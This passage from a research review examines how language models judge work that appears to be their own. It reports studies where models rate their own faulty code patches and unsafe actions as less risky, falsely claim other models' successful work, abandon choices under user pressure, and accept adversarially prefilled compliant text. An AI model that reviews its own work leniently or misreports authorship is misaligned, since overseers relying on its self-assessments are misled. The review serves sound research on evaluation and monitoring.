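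Wu used 200 pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection by Anthropic and tested fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model first picked the better response and explained why. Its reply stayed in the conversation, and the user's next message took one of three forms:

- In the false-claim condition, the user calmly named the wrong response, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A" after the model had chosen B, and asked what made it stronger.
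- In the control condition, the user wrote the same thing but named the response that the model had really chosen.
- In the pressure condition, the user named the model's choice correctly, then called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each reply as accepting or rejecting the user's claim or suggestion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the classification and agreed on 95.8% of the false-claim trials.

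Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In an earlier trial run with 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of the false claims. In the remaining case, it had first chosen Response B and criticised A as unhelpful and repetitive. After the user's message, it praised A as focused and clear, and criticised B for an unnecessary tangent.

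Most of these models did not adopt a position just because the user said the model had chosen it. This does not contradict Wang and Koch's results, because here the models could read their real choice, which conflicted with the false claim. A false label seems to have the most influence when the model has no record to compare it with.

Wu also ran a version in which the model's first reply was only a letter, with no explanation. Four of the fifteen models then accepted significantly more of the false claims, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted fewer, and six rejected nearly all false claims in both versions. Wu takes the increase as a sign that some models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring their own preferences.

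One problem with that interpretation is that the letter was still in the conversation, so a model that matched text could have compared "B" with the user's "A". The shorter reply left out a paragraph of reasons that conflicted with the user's request. Without those reasons, a model can more easily answer the question about A's strengths, and may do so just to be helpful. The classification counts such an answer as acceptance whether or not the model believes it chose A.

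Wu reports that models were also more likely to accept the false claim when they had initially chosen a different response from the human annotators. Wu treats this disagreement as a sign of a weak preference, but a model can strongly prefer a response that the annotators rejected, so the result may provide little evidence of how firmly the model held its view.

### Giving up a choice under pressure

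In the pressure condition, by contrast, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%, so at least half of them gave up their choice in more than nine cases out of ten. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false claim about what they had chosen.

Accepting a false claim and yielding to pressure are therefore separate behaviours. In the false-claim condition, the model can correct the user about which response it chose, whereas in the pressure condition the user describes the choice accurately and only disagrees with it. Many of the models that reliably pointed out which response they had chosen still abandoned it after two sentences of disagreement, so having the information to identify the choice as their own did little to make them keep it.

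Giving up a choice is not always a mistake on this task, because many of the pairs are close. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons in the collection. The rate also doesn't isolate the effect of self-attribution, because the user always credited the choice to the model. The models might have given up the same choice just as often, or more often, if the user had credited it to another AI.

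## How models rate work they have just produced

When a coding agent reviews its own patch (a proposed change to a program), the patch usually appears in an earlier assistant turn, with no statement of who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tested whether that position alone makes the review more lenient. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate the same work as more correct, or less risky, when the work appears to be its own.

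### Three ways to show the same patch

The model gives its rating in one of three formats:

- Fresh context: a new conversation opens with a user message that contains the work and asks for a rating.
- Later turn: the work stands in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the user asks for the work and a rating together, and the model writes both in one reply.

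The format determines who appears to have written the work. The experimenters vary the actual author separately, by taking the work either from the model that rates it (on-policy) or from another model or a person (off-policy). A patch by GPT-5 can therefore appear in Claude Sonnet 4's own turn or in a user's message to GPT-5.

The study reports on ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. Its method section also lists an eleventh, GPT-4o. In the main tasks, the models rated whether a patch fixed a real software problem, how great a security risk a patch posed, and how risky an action on a computer was, such as following a link in a scam email or forwarding a confidential document. Only the first task has an objective standard, which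 is whether the patch passes the software's own tests.

### Faulty code gains the most

The model's ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the model ranked about one pair incorrectly in a fresh context, eight in a later turn and eleven in the same turn, counting a tie as half an error.

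AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. An equal rise for all patches would not have changed it: if passing patches get 8 and failing ones get 4, adding two points to every rating leaves their order the same. Passing patches may have gained less partly because their ratings were already high and had little room to rise.

Some shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential information at 9 or 10 in a fresh context and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

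Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason in the security task and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias sometimes weakened after long reasoning. They think this may be because the conversation then looks less like one the model produced.

### The model's own work and another model's

The formats differ in wording as well as position. "Here is a proposed code patch" might invite more criticism than "Now rate the above patch". But these differences do not fully explain the leniency, because on the coding tasks a model was often less lenient towards another model's patch placed in its own turn. The rise was largest when the same model had written and rated the patch, and many other pairings showed no rise. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, AUROC was 0.99 in both the later-turn and same-turn formats.

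In a fresh context, the models separated their own good and bad patches almost perfectly. The explanation therefore can't be that a model overlooks the same mistake in reviewing that it made in writing, since it would then overrate its faulty patch in every format. The full effect occurs only when the model really generated the text and the text appears in its own turn.

Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Models can sometimes detect inserted text, so a model may not take another model's patch for its own even when the patch is placed in the assistant turn. Alternatively, a patch that the model would have written anyway fits the conversation well, and a favourable rating may just be the most likely way for such a conversation to continue.

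Developers who test a model's reviewing only on other models' work can therefore overestimate how well it will review its own. Moving the work to a new session is a simple precaution. *Cross-Context Review* found that a review in a new session worked better than a repeated review in the original one.

The computer-use task is an exception. Its 200 scenarios were fixed in advance, so the models rated actions they had not produced, but their ratings still shifted noticeably. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. A click has no style, which may be why a model accepts it as its own more readily than a page of someone else's code.

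Two features of this task make the result harder to interpret. The fresh-context version asks about an action that has not happened yet, while the other versions ask about one that has, so the versions differ in timing as well as authorship. The experimenters also kept only the cases in which the model went along with the premise, leaving out those in which it denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one.

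Results for essays that the rating models had not written are unclear. Khullar and colleagues write that models more often favoured essays attributed to them, but their ranking of the ten models shows that three shifted in their own favour and seven shifted against themselves. The shifts range from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. The ranking would match the text if the caption had the sign reversed.

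### Authorship stated in words

To test explicit attribution, Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the statement about who wrote them. The message credited the patch to the model rating it, to another model, or to no one. A model's average risk ratings under these three wordings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the patch appeared in the model's own turn, its risk rating dropped well below that range.

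*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports a clear effect of labels. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 0.43 points higher when a set was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had actually selected it. The two results are closer than they look, because this difference is about 7% of the length of the scale and half a point out of ten is 5%. With 4,800 ratings, even a modest shift is statistically clear.

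A difference between the two labels can also arise because a model lowers its ratings of work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did this, while rating selections labelled as its own almost exactly as it had rated them without a label. Claude Opus 4.7 instead raised its ratings of selections labelled as its own and didn't change its ratings of the others. When the same ten models rated research proposals from 1 to 10, the label "own" raised the overall rating by about 0.2 but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1.

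Labels therefore have some effect on ratings of finished work, but it is small compared with the effect of "your" on some models' moral judgements. This may be because a model can check a patch directly but has less evidence for judging a moral dilemma.

### Anchoring on an option or favouring the chosen one

Khullar and colleagues' multiple-choice test of anchoring used 1,200 exam questions, 600 ethics questions, and 1,000 invented questions that had no correct answer, so that models could not choose from knowledge.

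The test compares the rise in the model's rating of the option it chose with the rise in its ratings of the other options when the experimenters display those as its choice instead. Suppose a model chooses B and its rating of B then rises from 6 to 8, while its rating of each other option rises by one point when that option is displayed as the choice. One point of B's increase is then due to anchoring, and the other is specific to the option the model chose.

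The models selectively raised their ratings of their own choices, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than in the coding tasks. This counts against anchoring as the full explanation, but it does not establish attachment. The model chose B because it already leaned towards B, so being chosen is not the only difference between B and the other options. If the first rating was imprecise, that lean alone could raise B's rating on a second look. The unanswerable questions only partly remove this problem, since a model can lean towards an option without any relevant knowledge.

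### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

A model that overrates its work might still accept a specific improvement to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had models write short texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program, rather than a model, identified drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the violation without breaking another rule. They then showed the edit either to the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, or to a different model in a new conversation.

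Across 85 drafts by four models, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts and 20.4% of the good edits to other models' drafts. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

The comparison is less direct than in the coding study, because the fresh reader was always a different model and some models are stricter than others. All four kinds of author rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits, while the fresh readers rejected between 9% and 44%. Guey and Bougault also used fairly weak models, such as GPT-4o mini, because stronger models make too few mistakes on these rules. Still, the result suggests that models that rate their own work leniently don't necessarily resist a concrete fix when someone proposes one.

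### Preferring one's own text to a rival's

A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same work differently depending on whether the work appears to be its own. Self-preference, by contrast, is a model's tendency to favour its own text when judging it against another model's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it as scoring one's own outputs higher than others' when human annotators consider them of equal quality. Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), found a bias of this kind in all six models they examined. Because the two texts differ, the judge may be responding to their content rather than to any belief about who wrote them.

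(The term has a third use. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models attach positive words to their own names. When the experimenters told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured the name Gemini instead. This concerns an identity that the prompt assigns, not work that the model has produced.)

Current models also rank their own texts higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

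$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2 places. The average bias across all eight models was +1.22 places.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Bias in places | Comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher |
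|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column cannot measure bias by itself, because a model with better answers should win more often. The bias column is also limited, because a model has little room to overrate answers that other judges rank near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges ranked them second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place.

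Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 questions with the models' names on the answers. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. As with the patches, naming the author had little effect, and most of the preference appeared without any label.

### Recognition, familiarity and quality

A model may rate its own text higher because it recognises it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. They also fine-tuned models and found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text.

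However, models that appear to recognise their own work can instead be judging its quality. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models either which of two texts they had written or which was better, and the two answers were closely related. Models tended to claim the better text, so they identified their own work well when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Wang and colleagues found that some models similarly claimed successful coding runs more often than failed ones.

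St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When it later acted as a judge, it ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher on average. This is some of the best evidence that treating a text as one's own can raise its ranking. But the training rewarded the model for picking Qwen's text from two options, and a habit of picking that style could carry over to judging even if the model had no notion of authorship. The effect was also uneven, as Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower in five of seven conditions after ordinary training to recognise it.

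Another possible explanation is that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges that never saw their own answers. The same-family answers they judged came from a larger or smaller model. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the judges in three other families. Answers from all four families got more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

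The judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. They treat the figure as descriptive rather than as proof of a cause, because texts from one family may share other features that the judge rates highly.

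*Self- and Other-Labels* tested models on selections that contained none of their own wording. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing. Yet without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. This fits an explanation based on wording, though the judges may also have found the selections too hard to recognise.

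### How much remains after a quality baseline

The most ordinary reason for a judge to prefer its own answer is that the answer is better. Researchers can rule this out by looking only at cases where the judge's answer is wrong or inferior and the rival's is better. But a judge that got a question wrong is often unsure of the answer, so it may vote for a wrong answer about half the time, whoever wrote it.

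Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's poor answer with another model's poor answer to the same question. The rival's better answer stays the same. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own poor answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's poor answer})$$

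On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a self-preference of 23.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, which differed by 0.3 points from its rate for other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons across four earlier studies. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting had mixed effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

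The baseline controls for question difficulty but not for familiar wording, since the judge's own wrong answer is still written in the judge's style. The remaining 10.4% may therefore be partly due to style.

Uncertainty could also explain some of the bias in the medical rankings, where Ansari and colleagues did not use this baseline. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad will place them all near the middle on average, which raises the rank of a poor answer. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, so they could show a positive bias just by being poor judges. The same errors would have lowered the rank of the answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, because the other judges had placed them in the top half. Uncertainty therefore makes those two models' preference for their own answers look smaller than it is.

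## Whether models accept prefilled text as their own

Many self-attribution experiments, including those by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Tsui, insert an answer the model didn't write and present it as the model's own. They test the effect of ownership only if the model treats the inserted text as its own. If it doesn't, a weak effect may only mean that the insertion failed, and a strong effect must have another cause, such as the position of the text.

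### Detecting an insertion and departing from it

Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful and political topics because a model may reject text on those topics for its content, regardless of who wrote it. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which it chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice, either in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

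They measured two outcomes, detection and resistance. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning. For resistance, they checked whether the model's final position differed from the one in the inserted text. For example, a model that usually prefers indie games has resisted if it is given an opening praising blockbusters and still chooses indie games, even if it later answers "me" when asked about the opening.

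The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its usual choice.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never flagged its own text as inserted. It resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning, about half of that without detecting it. Across all models, places and directions, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, so how well a model detects insertions barely predicts how often it resists them.

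The detection rates depend heavily on how the experimenters ask. With the most effective wording, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. It did worse when the question only asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning insertion. The figure for reasoning also reflects where the inserted text appeared. The experimenters could not place text in Opus's hidden reasoning, so they used a visible block, which Opus rarely writes for casual questions.

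In most self-attribution experiments, researchers don't ask the model about insertions. Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. When asked, however, some models could tell original turns from replaced ones fairly well, so not mentioning a replacement doesn't show that a model accepts the text as its own.

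### Style and preference

To find out what the models were responding to, the experimenters had other models rewrite the inserted text in their own styles while keeping its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 in Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 23 in Claude Haiku 4.5. (If a model detects 10% of insertions, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to about 34%.) Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds by less than 2 in these models.

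Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance, meaning that the model departed from the insertion, by between 6.5 and 32 in all eight models. Rewriting the text had small and inconsistent effects on resistance. In Claude models, style mainly affects whether the model reports an insertion, but rewriting did not affect Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate.

Some models seem entirely unable to tell whether they wrote a text. When the experimenters rewrote the text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of it as not its own, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none in 2,076 trials. If a model claims even pirate dialect as its own, its answer of "me" is poor evidence that it has checked who wrote the text.

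A model can also abandon an inserted answer while still treating it as its own. When Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference, it often wrote "actually" or "on reflection", or gave its usual answer without comment. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with questions on ethics and AI safety. Resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Opus objected explicitly, it blamed the question or described the inserted answer as its own mistake, for example as overthinking.

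### Claiming successes and forgetting its own words

Whether a model claims work as its own can also depend on how well the work turned out. Wang and colleagues showed six models complete records of coding tasks, some done by the model itself and some by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one case, Gemini identified a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and claimed to remember the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

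The accuracy of these judgements varied with the material. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 was 80% accurate on coding records and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 was 41% accurate on coding records and 74% on chats. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not favour different material in each model. Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden labels that the testing software had left in certain messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as evidence.

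In the coding study by Khullar and colleagues, faulty patches gained the most from appearing to be the model's own. If claiming credit also determined ratings, models would have treated these patches as someone else's and judged them strictly. Both results can be true because the repair that Gemini claimed ended with a passing test, which made the outcome visible. A model that rates a patch has to work out for itself whether the patch is faulty.

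Models can misidentify who supplied even a single word. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task from psychology. For some word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second, while for others the model came up with the second word. When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. When asked after a list of 10 or 20 words, and without feedback, they identified only 38% of their own words but 76% of the user's.

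The average of those two figures is 57%, slightly better than guessing, so the main change was a tendency to credit the user. The task is harder than reading a role marker, because the user's words also appeared in the model's turns when it repeated them. Still, the conversation contained all the information needed to answer correctly. Therefore, a model that defends an answer from several turns earlier may not be relying on an accurate record of who gave it.

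### Less uncertainty after its own text

A model might also respond differently to its own text without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measured as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

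Llama 3.1 70B processed answers to the same 20 prompts written by itself and by four other models. The post-trained version had clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on the others, especially when they appeared in the assistant turn. The base version's entropy on the same texts was almost the same regardless of which model had written them.

To rule out the possibility that Llama's answers are easier for any model to predict, G. and Lindsey tested five models on one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This advantage grew with model size, from roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

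They also followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through its training. The base model showed no advantage for its own text. After training on example answers, the model showed an advantage, but only in the assistant turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers extended the advantage to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

Surprise appears to be part of the cause. A token is surprising when the model gave it a low probability, and G. and Lindsey found that the model's internal state tracks how surprising the latest token was. Steering that state towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering it towards lower surprise lowered it. A model's own text contains few tokens that surprise it, so this mechanism could lower the entropy even if the model has no internal record of who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey call the effect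 implicit recognition, but they leave open how the model distinguishes its own text from other text.

Post-trained models also tend to settle on a topic before they write the first word. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, post-trained Llama chose from a much narrower range of foods than its base version did. If the experimenters made the post-trained version begin with a different food, its entropy was higher for the rest of the answer than when the user had asked for that food. The base version's entropy was higher when the user had asked for the food.

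### How a model checks for a prefill

In another experiment, G. and Lindsey told Llama to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. As a model processes text, it stores a set of numbers for each token and uses them to compute later tokens. To examine Llama's report, the experimenters replaced the numbers stored for a prompt such as "Think of a food" with those for a matching prompt such as "Describe haggis".

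When the experimenters had prefilled an answer, such as one about haggis, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap, depending on the subject. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of five subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap could also make the model report a prefill that had never happened. For example, if the model had freely chosen another food, swapping in the stored numbers for "Describe haggis" could have this effect. The swap caused such false reports in all eight subjects tested, though not at every point where the experimenters tried it.

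The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on a prefill. The verdict also did not depend on the internal directions that track surprise and entropy, since applying only the part of the change along those directions left it the same. A model's report about authorship and its lower uncertainty after its own text thus come from different mechanisms, and one may be a poor guide to the other.

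G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But the numbers for "Describe haggis" also contain the request for haggis. An answer about haggis fits that request and an answer about pizza doesn't, so the model could reach the same verdicts by comparing the answer with the question. A swap that changed the planned topic but not the question would distinguish the two explanations.

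### Making an inserted word seem intended

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier tried to change a model's apparent intention more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied that it was an accident.

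Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. The test covered 50 sentence-word pairs. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result. Adding the matching word's pattern after the inserted word, while the model processed the user's question, did not have the same effect either.

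The result suggests that a model decides whether it meant a word partly from internal states that existed before the word appeared. If it used only the visible text, the change should have made no difference. However, the added pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" look like a natural reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but this doesn't rule out a change in how the model interpreted it. Lindsey also describes a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer from the text and consulting a stored intention, and the experiment does not show where in that range the models fall.

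The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The comparison uses the strength and location of the added pattern that worked best for each model, so it shows the largest effect obtained rather than a typical one.

### Partial replications

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question without first adding anything to their internal states. They inserted compliant text at the start of the models' replies to harmful requests. Where this changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the resulting replies. Qwen3 14B made the clearest distinction, claiming 12.7% of these replies as intended, compared with about 87% of its replies without inserted text.

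Much of this apparent recognition is a reaction to harmful content. When the experimenters inserted harmless text unrelated to the request, the Qwen models identified it as their own about as often as they did their actual replies, though two Gemma models did distinguish it. When the experimenters removed an internal direction that the models use to refuse requests, the difference between inserted and natural replies nearly disappeared in all six models tested. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their response, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not text had been inserted.

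Lindsey's study includes a related test that other researchers have repeated. The experimenter adds a concept to the model's internal state and asks whether the model detects an "injected thought". Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials, but it tested only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual but often could not identify the concept.

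The open models' results also depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters hardly ever reported an earlier injection by default. After reading a document on how such detection might work, it reported 39.9% of the injections and falsely reported one in 0.8% of the trials without an injection. Another post, *Introspection or entropy?*, tested 14 open models and traced the changes in their yes-or-no answers to how confident those answers had been before the injection. Lindsey's control with an unrelated word guards against that problem in the prefill experiment. But none of these studies repeats the prefill experiment with altered internal states, so the evidence that a model can be made to accept an inserted word comes from Anthropic's own models.

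### Why inserted answers have an effect in some experiments and not in others

Inserted answers clearly affected the models' confidence in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, and the planted moral verdicts in Huang and Zhang's study often persisted. But when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the rating model's own turn, the leniency often disappeared. It sometimes appeared with inserted work on other tasks, such as judging harmful code. Several differences between the experiments could explain the mixed results.

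One possible explanation is the amount of text, since a long patch can show another model's style in a way that a single letter cannot. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because Tsui's long worked solutions, also written by another model, produced a larger gap in correction than one-line answers did. None of these experiments varied length alone.

Wang and colleagues tested style separately and found that, for casual preferences, a style unlike the model's own did not seem to weaken the text's influence. The result might differ for ratings, and nobody has yet tested whether a model judges its own patch more strictly after another model rewrites it without changing what it does.

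The content of the answer also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted opposing text most often when its own preference was very stable, although detection stayed about the same. If a model would almost never give the inserted answer, it may therefore abandon that answer because it disagrees, regardless of who wrote it. Disagreement cannot explain every result, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence even in some wrong answers that the models rejected when the user gave them.

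The tasks also differ in that Tsui's models had to continue an unfinished turn, while Khullar's had to rate a finished piece of work. Wang and colleagues found different rates of resistance in unfinished and finished turns, but the insertions also differed in length, and only the finished turn came with a request for a final answer. Their comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of whether the turn was finished.

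The findings may conflict partly because the studies use different measures. An equal rise in all ratings would leave Khullar and colleagues' AUROC unchanged, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would count it as a bias. This difference explains at most part of the conflict, because many pairings in the coding study showed no rise in ratings either.

The entropy results also fit the idea that a model rates its own work leniently because it finds the text easy to predict. Testing this would require measuring entropy, ratings and claims of authorship on the same patches. Familiarity would be the better explanation if leniency varied with entropy but not with the claims, while recognition would be the better one if leniency disappeared only for patches that the model denied writing.

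Until someone runs such a test, finding no effect with inserted text is weak evidence that a model would treat its own text impartially. A clear effect is good evidence that putting text in the assistant turn affects how the model responds, but the model may not regard that text as its own.

### Which models still accept prefills

These tests are hard to repeat on commercial models. Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of models and providers, covering 14 developers, and only 23 reliably continued a sentence that the experimenters had begun. Just eight models also had enough stable preferences for the main experiment.

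Claude Opus 4.5 was among them. In later Claude models, outside researchers can edit only complete earlier turns, which is where Opus 4.5 detected the fewest insertions. Researchers can still insert text in all three places in open models, but the three open models in the main experiment (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never detected it.

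## The model's own answer against a user's or another model's

When an experiment compares the model's own answer with the user's, the two answers also differ in how much deference they invite. Chat models tend to shift towards what the user says or seems to want, regardless of its merit (sycophancy), and this can hide a preference for their own answers.

Suppose a model accepts an unattributed answer 50% of the time. Presenting the answer as the model's own adds 10 points, and presenting it as the user's adds 25. An experimenter who compares only those two versions finds 60% against 75% and concludes that the model has no attachment to its own answers. If the developer then trains the model against sycophancy and the user's 25 points shrink to 5, the experimenter finds 60% against 55% and concludes that the model prefers its own answers, although presenting an answer as the model's own still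 adds the same 10 points.

### How models respond to an objection

Early experiments on sycophancy simply questioned the model's answer. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues asked models a question and then challenged the reply, for example with "Are you sure?" According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the models reversed about 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Some reversals corrected wrong answers, but more replaced right answers with wrong ones, which is why accuracy fell.

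More recent models differ in which kind of objection changes their answers. Huang and Zhang compared users who state the opposite verdict with users who only dispute the model's verdict. On moral stories, a fairly confident opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opposite opinion raised the rate by 3 points and the mild dispute by 15. Across ten models, the ranking under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other.

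Models also change their answers in different ways, which a single rate of changed answers would not distinguish. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by calculating again. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without visible calculation, and when the user stated an opposite opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

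### Why another model's answer is not a neutral comparison

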